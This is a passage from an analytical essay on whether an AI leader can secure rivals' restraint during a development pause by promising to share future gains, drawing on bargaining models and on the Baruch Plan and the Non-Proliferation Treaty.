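A leader that wants to stay ahead during a pause can offer the laggards a share of the future gains from its lead. The offer costs little at signing because the money would come from AI that nobody has built yet. In a triggered agreement, the purpose of this promise to the laggards is to change what the leader does.

### How a promise to the laggards holds back the leader

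A leader that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up. In Gan's two-country model, this fear of "falling behind an unpaced rival" makes restraint so hard for one country alone. Laggards can close the gap by racing or by stealing the leader's models, and they can hold the leader back by sabotaging its data centres. A laggard that expects a share of the leader's gains has less reason to do any of these things, because winning would add less to what it already expects and sabotage would destroy gains it expects to share. The leader can then slow down with less risk to its lead.

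*Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen's essay on American strategy, proposes offering competitors benefits in return for restraint. For example, the United States could give them specialised AI systems for defence if they stop some high-risk development and refrain from stealing American models. With its lead secure, the United States could spend longer on safety research and testing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this mechanism among competing companies that pledge in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Each company gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. The fastest company wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader adopts as much safety as it can without tempting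 its nearest rival to overtake it by being more reckless.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and each company considers losing as bad as a disaster. The formulas then give the leader a safety level of 0.4. If the winner must give half its winnings to causes that each company values at 60% of the same money in its own hands, the rival gains something even if it loses. It is therefore less willing to take risks to win, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.64. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, even though it gives half the prize away, and the rival's rises from 0 to 0.19.

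Sharing benefits the leader only when a rival is close enough to threaten it. A leader ahead by 1 or more could be completely safe and still win, so sharing would only cost it money.

How much a smaller prize would slow a race depends on how much of the racing comes from competition for the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this for three AI companies. In the main scenario, the companies race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. Competition for the prize explains roughly 65% of the difference in risk, and the rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. If racing carries a 25% risk, competition for the prize explains 44%. Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the companies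 race as hard as the scenario required, so these figures aren't independent evidence that the prize matters this much.

States also compete for power, and a share of the leader's income leaves that competition in place.

In the earlier worked example, with a prize of 300 and a 0.5 risk of disaster, complying was worth 100 to the leader and defecting 130. Suppose the 100 is an average: complying is worth 140 if the laggards stay behind and 20 if they overtake the leader, which has a one-in-three chance of happening. A promise that removed this chance would raise the value of complying to 140. The leader could then give away up to 10 and still prefer to stay in the agreement, without any payment from the laggards. If the promise only halved the chance, complying would be worth 120, which is still less than defecting.

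The promise eases the leader's fear of being overtaken but does not make it want the prize less. A leader that put the risk of disaster at 0.2 would value defection at 220 and would leave the agreement even if no laggard could overtake it.

### Four premises

For a promise between states to secure the leader's position, four things have to be true:

1. The laggards prefer a sure share to racing.
2. The leader can deliver the share.
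3. The leader will deliver it when the time comes.
4. The laggards believe that it will.

If all four premises are true, the laggards have a reason to hold back and the leader can slow down without losing its lead. The first premise is the easiest to defend with numbers, and the third is the hardest because the leader may no longer need anything from the laggards by the time their share is due.

### Whether a sure share is better than a gamble

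Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals that are possible only while the future is uncertain, supports the first premise with an example. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could override all other states. Each has an even chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. They can instead agree to take 5,000 each.

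A state that cared only about the average outcome would value the gamble and the agreed 5,000 units equally, since the gamble also averages about 5,000. Forethought assumes instead that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a state, so utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources. One unit then has a utility of 0, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. An even chance of either averages 2, which is the utility of a guaranteed 100 units, one-fiftieth of the agreed 5,000.

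With the same numbers, a freeze alone would fail. Keeping 10 units each permanently has a utility of 1 and racing has a utility of 2, so both states would rather race. Adding a promise to share the gains makes the agreement far better than racing.

The laggard would also accept much less than half. At even odds, any sure share above 100 units, or 1% of the total, is better than the gamble. The leader could therefore offer the laggard a good deal with a share of a few per cent, and keep nearly everything, including its dominance. Such an offer would be benefit-sharing rather than the power-sharing that an even split of all future resources would involve.

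The room for a deal depends on how much the states dislike risk. A government that valued every unit equally would demand about 5,000 units to give up an even gamble, leaving nothing to bargain over. A government that saw any second place as a defeat might refuse even that.

Moderate overconfidence would not make the two governments' demands incompatible. If both were 80% sure of winning, each would want at least 1,585 units, and the two demands would easily fit within 10,000. Equally confident governments would make incompatible demands only if each put its own chance of winning above about 92%.

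A laggard might also take the share and race in secret, so the comparison holds only if it would lose the share by racing. That requires inspectors who can detect a hidden programme.

### What the trigger does to the surplus

Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Racing then has a utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. The United States will give up the race for any sure amount above 10^(4p), and China for any sure amount above 10^(4(1 − p)).

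An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.70. The United States accepts if 4p is at most 3.70, so p can be no higher than 0.925. China accepts if 4(1 − p) is at most 3.70, so p can be no lower than 0.075. Both therefore accept an even split only if each side's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept:

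| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

A trigger that shows who is ahead pushes p, the probability that the United States wins, towards 0 or 1. A deal is still possible when p is 0.99, but the United States would insist on at least 91% of everything. The surplus from a deal disappears when one side is practically certain to win, because that side no longer has any risk to insure against.

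Both sides should therefore expect to lose by waiting, even if one is already ahead. Suppose the United States has a 0.8 chance of winning, and news next year will move this to 0.65 or 0.95 with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 now and will average about 6,630 after the news.

The leader may still be tempted to wait. If the two states always split the surplus evenly, signing now is worth about 5,790 units to the United States and 4,210 to China. Waiting is worth about 6,500 to the United States, even allowing for the risk, because the news might strengthen its position, but only about 2,980 to China. China could offer the United States 6,750 to sign now and keep 3,250, and both would be better off than if they waited. Forethought makes the general point that the side that is behind can compensate the leader for giving up the advantage of delay. This side payment comes out of the surplus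 that would have been lost by waiting.

Bova and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about waiting. In their model, companies often still want a windfall clause after they learn who is ahead, and their reasons to join are strongest when the race is most dangerous. Their result differs from Forethought's because racing in their model can destroy the prize, whereas in Forethought's example it only determines who gets it.

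Suppose that the race in Forethought's example also has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both states with 1 unit, and that an agreement would remove this danger. At p = 0.99, the least that the United States would accept falls from 9,120 units to about 1,470, and the surplus rises from 9% of the total to 85%. An 8% risk would be enough to make the United States accept an even split, even if it were otherwise sure to win. These figures probably overstate the deal's appeal, because logarithmic utility makes a state very cautious. They still show that a leader would want a deal after the trigger if it feared disaster, but not if it expected to win safely.

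### Whether the leader would have anything to deliver

The second premise can fail because the state making the promise may not own the gains. Justen notes that the profits from advanced AI might keep going mainly to companies, leaving the US government with little more than higher tax revenue. Washington could tax the companies more heavily or acquire equity in them, but it would be promising foreigners money that it first had to take from its own firms. Justen thinks a close partnership between the government and the companies is possible within a decade, which would make larger promises more realistic.

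An agreement that pauses the most profitable kinds of development also delays the laggards' income for as long as the pause lasts. A laggard that values next year's money at 90% of this year's would value a share due in ten years at only about 35% of its face value.

The leader can reduce this problem by sharing income from its existing models, which companies could keep selling during a pause, though that income is much smaller than the windfall that made the promise attractive.

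### A debt that falls due when the leader is strongest

Even a leader with plenty to share has less reason to do so once it is dominant. Fearon gives the standard account of this commitment problem. When one state is about to become much stronger, both states may prefer a deal in which the rising state promises not to exploit its new strength. But once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and the other state will have to accept them. The other state can foresee this, so it may go to war while it still has a chance.

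In this account the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. This can happen without either side misjudging the other's intentions, since both understand what the rising state will be able to do. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War, whose growing power Austria and Germany feared. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been believable, because a stronger Russia could have pushed further and Austria would have had to give way.

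Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a rising state can credibly promise others only what is left after it takes as much as it could secure by itself. No state will accept less than that, whatever it has signed.

Suppose the gains from AI will be worth 1,000, with 20 arriving before the leader becomes dominant. After that, the leader could secure 970 of the remaining 980 whatever the others did. It can therefore credibly offer the laggards at most 30, which is the first 20 plus the 10 it could not secure later. Suppose also that a race would leave the leader with 600 and the laggards with 100, and would destroy the other 300. A treaty that gave the leader 700 and the laggards 300 would be better for both. The laggards would still race, because racing gives them 100 and they could expect to collect at most 30 of the 300 promised by the treaty.

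In Powell's general condition, a deal fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. Here the amount the leader can secure rises by 370, from 600 to 970, which is more than the surplus of 300 that a race would destroy. Promising the laggards more doesn't help, because the problem is how much they can collect.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would much prefer a share of the resulting abundance to a nuclear war, if the winner could guarantee that share. Without a guarantee, they may have a reason to attack before the leader develops superintelligence.

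Justen lists several ways states make ordinary promises credible, including a record of keeping past promises, outside inspection, treaties that Congress has ratified, agreed penalties and small reversible steps. All of them depend on the leader losing something if it breaks its word. Justen warns that they may stop working as a state approaches a decisive advantage, because it could then ignore sanctions, inspectors and its own reputation without losing much.

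This undermines the fourth premise as well as the third. According to Justen, other states may refuse any deal if they believe the leader will become too strong to punish, whether or not they are right. Sincerely intending to pay would not help the leader, because the laggards have to decide before they can tell whether it is sincere. The government that signed might also be out of office by the time the share fell due.

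By Forethought's own numbers, if a winner with 10,000 units gave away 100, its utility would fall from 4 to 3.996, while the loser's would rise from 0 to about 2. The richer the winner, the less it loses by keeping a modest promise, so even mild concern for its reputation or for other people might be enough to make it do so. Real governments don't always take everything they can, though Powell's limit assumes that they do.

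This reply works better for a small share than a large one, and it depends on the laggards trusting the leader's goodwill. A country with little to lose might take that chance, but China would be giving up a real possibility of winning, and it would have no remedy if a future American government decided to keep the last 1% too.

### Concessions that begin at once

Other research suggests that a state can sometimes use concessions to stop a rival's weapons programme without a guarantor. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models repeated bargaining between two states, one of which could build nuclear weapons. Building them is costly but would get that state better terms from then on. The other state can make concessions, offer nothing or start a preventive war.

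The rival need not offer the potential builder anything if it can credibly threaten war or if the weapons are too expensive to be worth building. Otherwise, it makes concessions immediately and keeps making them. The potential builder accepts because it gets most of what the weapons would have won without paying for them.

Suppose two states divide 100 a year, and one of them could build weapons. That state gets 20 without weapons and would get 50 with them, but building them would cost the equivalent of 10 a year, leaving it with 40. If its rival offers it a share of 42 every year, it does better by not building. The rival keeps 58, compared with the 50 it would keep if the other state were armed. The rival has a reason to keep paying, because the other state would start building if the payments stopped.

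Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) emphasises that the builder's threat never goes away, so the payments must continue. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the book that contains the model, Spaniel recalls setting out to prove that concessions to Iran were bound to fail, but finding that they could work in theory.

The exception, which matters most for AI, is that these deals fail if the potential builder expects to lose the ability to build. Its rival would stop paying once that happened, so it builds while it still can (CISAC, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, 2016, a summary of a Stanford talk by Spaniel). *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2019) uses this to explain the Soviet bomb of 1949. After the Second World War, exhaustion kept the United States from credibly threatening a preventive war, but Moscow expected that to change.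 It had to build before then, or it would have had nothing to bargain with later.

### Whether the model carries over to AI

If the model is applied to benefit-sharing, the leader is the paying state and a laggard is the potential builder. The leader makes concessions every year, and the laggard refrains from racing as long as the concessions continue.

This could work during a genuine pause, because the laggard keeps its ability to race and can resume development if the leader stops paying. China has this option because it is less than a year behind. A state with no frontier AI industry has no race to resume, so the leader has no reason to pay it under the model. The model also rewards the ability to race, and Justen worries that states might speed up their AI programmes to earn a larger share.

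Once the leader resumes development and pulls away, the laggard is like a state that expects to lose the ability to build. It can predict that the concessions will end when it can no longer catch up, so it has a reason to race before then. When the leader is approaching a decisive advantage, Spaniel's model therefore leads to the same conclusion as Powell's.

The speed of AI development weakens the laggard's threat even before that point. A state that stops receiving concessions for nuclear restraint can usually restart its programme before its rival becomes invulnerable. But in Gan's two-country model, a leader that defects after a two-year pause needs less than four months to gain a decisive lead. A laggard would have to notice the missed payment, restart its own research and catch up within that time.

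The surplus also has a different source. In Spaniel's model, both states gain because nobody has to pay for the weapons. Racing in AI is expensive too, but governments and investors expect it to pay for itself, so saving the money may not leave either side better off. The gain from an AI deal has to come mainly from avoiding disaster, which is worth little to a government that doesn't expect one.

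The timing does carry over. The leader should start paying while the laggards can still respond to a default, rather than save the whole share for the end. Forethought suggests a version in which two powers grow in proportion, watch each other closely and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other's strength and no single breach can be decisive. A deal could also cover the next twenty years and leave the rest for later negotiation, but whichever side was stronger by then would dictate the new terms. Knowing this, both sides might race to become the stronger one.

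Fearon offers a more direct solution, in which a rising state transfers some of the sources of its new strength to its rival so that the rising state has less power to break its word. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to gain some too. An AI leader could similarly give laggards computing power, advanced models or a veto over how the leader used its own. This would make the promise believable because the laggards could defend their share, but the leader would be sharing power and reducing the lead that the promise was supposed to protect.

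A leader that wants to keep a decisive advantage can therefore credibly promise laggards only what it can hand over before it gains that advantage, plus whatever they expect it to give out of goodwill. To make larger promises credible, it has to accept a smaller lead. The United States offered to do this in 1946, when it proposed to give up its atomic weapons once international controls were working.

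## The Baruch Plan and the leader's deferred concession

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs or factories that could produce the explosive for them. That June, it offered to place its atomic plants under an international authority, give up its bombs and share the civilian uses of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when influential people in the state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

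Under the Baruch Plan, other states would first open their territory to inspectors and leave the most dangerous work to the international authority. The United States would destroy its bombs only once these arrangements were working. This created a commitment problem, because the United States would still hold every bomb when it was due to keep its promise.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In December 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a proposal to bring to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency; Robert Oppenheimer, a leading physicist from the wartime bomb project; and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. *A Report on the International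 Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, set out the plan they agreed on in March.

The consultants thought a ban policed only by inspectors would fail. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out how its owner meant to use the plutonium, and rival governments would be tempted to deceive them. The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN own every uranium and thorium mine, every refinery and every plant that made material for bombs. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. For anyone else, an activity such as opening a uranium mine would itself be illegal, so inspectors would not have to establish its purpose.

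Controlling the uranium mines looked feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed rare. By the 1950s, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), uranium had proved too abundant for this to work.

The Authority would have had no army able to defend its plants against their host countries. The consultants instead proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs, and the resulting race would start from roughly equal positions. In a later American estimate, a state that seized a working plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A state starting from nothing would need several years. The arrangement would thus have given other states about a year's warning and the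 means to respond, without making them rely on the Authority for protection.

### What the laggards were to receive

The civilian benefits would have arrived slowly. Early on, the Authority could have supplied radioactive tracers for medicine and research, and leased material for small laboratory reactors. Barnard and colleagues warned that it could not license national power reactors for several years, because its own plants would not have made enough fuel. The scientists they relied on expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil rather than compete with them, and thought it would probably matter more as a research tool.

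The consultants also assumed that the Authority could "denature" its fuel, treating it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is technically impossible. The plan would therefore have helped states towards a bomb more than its designers realised.

Tracers and laboratory reactors were a form of benefit-sharing. Large plants on Soviet territory would have been power-sharing of the kind Fearon suggested, because they would have given the Soviet Union the means to respond to an American breach. Until the plan reached that point, the Soviet Union would have depended on American goodwill, because the main plants would still have been in Tennessee and Washington State.

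Barnard and colleagues required control of raw materials to come first, because the rest of the system depended on it, but left the timing of most other steps to negotiation, including when the United States would stop making bombs. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop either when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. The committee also estimated that sharing the information needed for the talks would shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by a year at most.

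In the passage on the transition reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants also reassured Americans that if the plan broke down midway, the plants would still be in the United States and "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet reader could see that same American advantage as a reason to distrust the plan.

### Baruch's changes

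President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rewrote parts of it. His version left mining and refining to private industry under the Authority's supervision, but the Authority would still manage the plants that could make material for bombs.

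Baruch's most conspicuous addition was a call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which he made in his speech of June 14, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto such measures, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect a state that broke this agreement.

Critics thought the veto was a distraction. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. But giving up the veto would have weakened the Soviet Union's position, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The rule was also less equal than it looked, because until the last stage only the United States would have had bombs, and other states could hardly have punished it for keeping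 them.

Baruch also made the order of concessions more explicit. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey all of the world's uranium and thorium. Control would then take effect in stages set by the treaty. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system was in "effective operation", with punishments in place. Baruch explained that before a country gave up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it".

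The survey would have revealed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process while losing little. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman in July. He argued that the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

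### Gromyko's reverse order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with a treaty of his own. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, started from the step that Baruch had put last:

| Step | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of raw materials | Among the first steps | No survey before the ban |
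| End of bomb production | Once controls worked | When the treaty took effect |
| Destruction of existing bombs | Once controls worked | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment of violators | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept in the Security Council |

Washington could not accept this because the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs. But Gromyko's treaty targeted the weapons, not the raw materials and research behind them, so the United States would presumably have kept much of what it needed to build bombs again. It also had few bombs to destroy, fewer than 20 even in 1947.

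Each order placed the risk on the side that moved first. Some invented numbers show how much trust each would have required. Suppose that having no treaty is worth 30 to the Soviet Union, a completed treaty is worth 60, and a treaty that the United States abandons after the inspections is worth 10. If q is the chance that the United States finishes the process, the Soviet Union accepts the American order when

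60q + 10(1 − q) ≥ 30

so q must be at least 40%.

Suppose instead that the United States disarms first. Having no treaty is worth 70 to it, because it is ahead, and a completed treaty is worth 80. If it disarms and the Soviet Union then secretly builds a bomb, it gets 20. To move first, it would therefore have to be at least 83% sure that the Soviet Union would comply. The leader needs more trust to move first because it already does well without a treaty. The schedules it is willing to sign will therefore tend to put its own concession late, when the laggards have the most reason to doubt that it will follow through.

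Neither plan exchanged inspections for bombs in small steps like those of the seal treaty. The State Department's plan of December 1945 had been more flexible, since it allowed a later stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Smaller exchanges would have reduced what each side could lose at any one step, but a handful of hidden bombs would still have mattered a great deal when nobody else had any.

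### From the UN vote to the Soviet test

The two sides argued about the order for the rest of the year. In August, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or have no treaty.

The Soviet position on inspection then shifted. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* includes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October, a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On November 9, he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had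 a veto.

That concession left open when the United States would disarm. At the end of December, ten of the Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could block it.

Gromyko explained his objection to the UN Security Council on February 14, 1947 (*Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He complained that the American plan postponed a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, until states had worked out a broad system of controls. He wanted the ban at once, with work on controls to continue afterwards, and pointed out that states had managed to ban the use of poison gas. He also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, but added that no country could keep one for long.

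By then the plan was "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, although token debate continued. UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* reports that in November 1948 Soviet diplomats received draft instructions to treat production quotas for atomic materials as useless without a ban on the weapons. More than three years after the talks began, delegates in the UN General Assembly were still quarrelling over Soviet quotations from the covering letter of March 1946. In that letter, Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

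Both countries kept working on bombs while they negotiated, so the delay did the Soviet Union little harm. The American stockpile grew to more than 100 bombs by 1949. In August of that year the Soviet Union tested its first, ending the monopoly that the United States had offered to give up.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved it. This makes it hard to learn much about any one cause. If Stalin would have refused every version, his refusal of this one does not prove that a better order of steps would have failed with another government.

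The evidence that Stalin would have refused is strong. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. The cables show that he and Molotov paid close attention to how their position looked, which is consistent with their treating the talks mainly as propaganda. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

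But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin refused for this reason, his refusal is evidence that a leader's deferred promise is hard to believe. He may instead have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, which would make the promise irrelevant. Gromyko's remark does not show which is true, although Stalin's lack of concern about an arms race suggests that he had little reason to accept even a promise he believed.

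He would also have been right to doubt the Americans. The March report seems to have been a sincere proposal, but it had weaker support higher up. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. Baruch thought the United States could insist on its own terms because "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*). Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a weaker one, since they expected to stay ahead for decades. Some officials saw the talks mainly as a way to satisfy the public and then blame the Soviet Union.

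Their confidence owed much to General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and from November 1945 usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb; it needed less than four. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the government's wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so other officials could not easily challenge his estimate. If the United States could expect 20 years alone with the bomb, it would lose more by giving it up.

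The order of steps gave even a willing Soviet government good reasons to refuse. A survey of its mines and laboratories would have revealed targets for American bombers, and several American generals and writers openly favoured a preventive war in those years. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, focused its first detailed attack on the plan's stages, asking why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the adviser who urged Molotov to be more active, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

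Reordering the steps might not have been enough, however. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer's view that the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and reports that Oppenheimer thought the United States should have dealt with the Soviet Union directly at the highest level instead of through the UN.

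A more speculative explanation is that the civilian benefits were too far off. Zaidi and Dafoe do not list this among the main obstacles, but Gromyko's speech of February 1947 gives it some support. He argued that states were still using atomic energy only to make weapons, and a government that believed this would have put little value on a share of the peaceful uses. In the example above, if the value of the completed treaty to the Soviet Union fell from 60 to 35, the confidence in American good faith that the Soviet Union needed before accepting would rise from 40% to 80%. But the Soviet Union would have had to give up a weapon it thought it needed, and cheap electricity would have been a poor substitute even if it had arrived at once.

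### No payment to the leader

The Baruch Plan tested whether a leader could win restraint from other states by promising to give up its lead later. None of those states offered to compensate the United States, so the case doesn't show whether they could have paid a leader to give up its lead. American officials had to judge the plan on the security it would bring, and many of them thought the United States would be safer with the bomb. A side payment might have made the plan more attractive to them, but the Soviet Union, devastated by the war, probably couldn't have afforded much.

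The Soviet Union did have political concessions to offer, and Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, considered asking for them before the bomb was public. In December 1944, he advised President Roosevelt to demand something substantial in return for atomic information, such as more freedom inside the Soviet Union. In June 1945, he suggested that the demands could include a settlement over eastern Europe. By September, he had decided that Moscow would never agree and that the danger was too great to wait. He then proposed that the Soviet Union give up atomic development in return for the peaceful applications and a promise not to use the bomb.

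Stimson first considered a side payment to the leader, the United States, and ended up favoring a form of benefit-sharing. The American government dropped the side payment before anyone could find out what Stalin would concede. He would have had to give up control over territory his armies occupied or change his own rule, so Stimson was probably right to be pessimistic.

The American lead was also easier to give up than a lead in AI might be. Barnard and colleagues told Americans that their monopoly would fade within five to twenty years with or without a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a state is sure it can strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops helping. If the United States had broken its promise in 1946, a laggard could still have hoped to protect itself by building a modest arsenal,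 but a laggard in AI might have no equivalent level of capability that would make it safe.

The United States and the Soviet Union had also not agreed on anything before the bomb existed, when each knew less about what it would be giving up. In 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt's main impression was that Bohr might be a security risk.

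## The peaceful-use bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's speech. The United States and the Soviet Union co-sponsored it, and this time neither offered to destroy its bombs at any particular stage. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states with nuclear technology promised to help them with its civilian uses. This exchange, the peaceful-use bargain, is a common model for proposals to share the benefits of AI.

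### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

The offer of civilian help predates the treaty. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Under the proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, the United States, as the leader, would have given up material it could otherwise have used in bombs. But Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

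The agency never received a large stockpile. Instead, Congress changed the law in 1954 to let Americans share civilian nuclear technology, and the United States signed agreements to supply dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its founding statute, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), required it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. The plan's help for laggards therefore survived without the part that would have reduced the leaders' stockpiles.

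The superpowers' joint draft of the NPT in August 1967 recognised every member's right to civilian nuclear energy but had no article on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons wanted more in return for agreeing not to acquire them. By January 1968, they had obtained a requirement that more advanced members help with civilian nuclear energy, and a promise of disarmament talks.

### What the treaty exchanges

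The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
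|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons or help other states to get them | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material |
| IV | Must help with civilian uses if they can | Have a right to civilian nuclear energy, and must also help others if they can |
| V | Must share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost | Are entitled to those benefits |
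| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Must do the same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | May do the same |

Safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted civilian material to weapons. The treaty required its original members to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days, and each agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks.

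Article IV specifies no amount of aid, no delivery date and no penalty for giving too little, whereas the seal treaty guaranteed exact percentages of each year's skins. Article VI has no deadline either. It would therefore be hard for a laggard to prove that a leader had broken its side of the treaty, even though inspectors could prove a violation by the laggard.

Article V is the part of the treaty most like a promise to share future gains from AI. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The nuclear powers promised to provide this service to the other members as cheaply as possible, without charging for the research behind it. The technology never became practical, so the other members got nothing from the promise. A lagging state that accepted a share of future gains from AI would also risk getting nothing, even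 if the leader was honest.

Civilian nuclear help can persuade a state to join the treaty only if the state could not get that help otherwise. But Article III let members sell nuclear material to states outside the treaty and required inspections only of that material. The main supplier states did not agree until 1992 to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and in 2008 they exempted India from this requirement, though it had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons.

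The treaty did give laggards one source of collective leverage, because after 25 years its members would decide by majority vote whether to extend it. In 1995, they extended it indefinitely in return for new promises on disarmament and more thorough reviews. Since then, a dissatisfied state has been able to threaten only its own departure. An AI agreement that needed periodic renewal would preserve the recipients' leverage, but it would also let the leader leave at each renewal.

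### Who gave up the weapon

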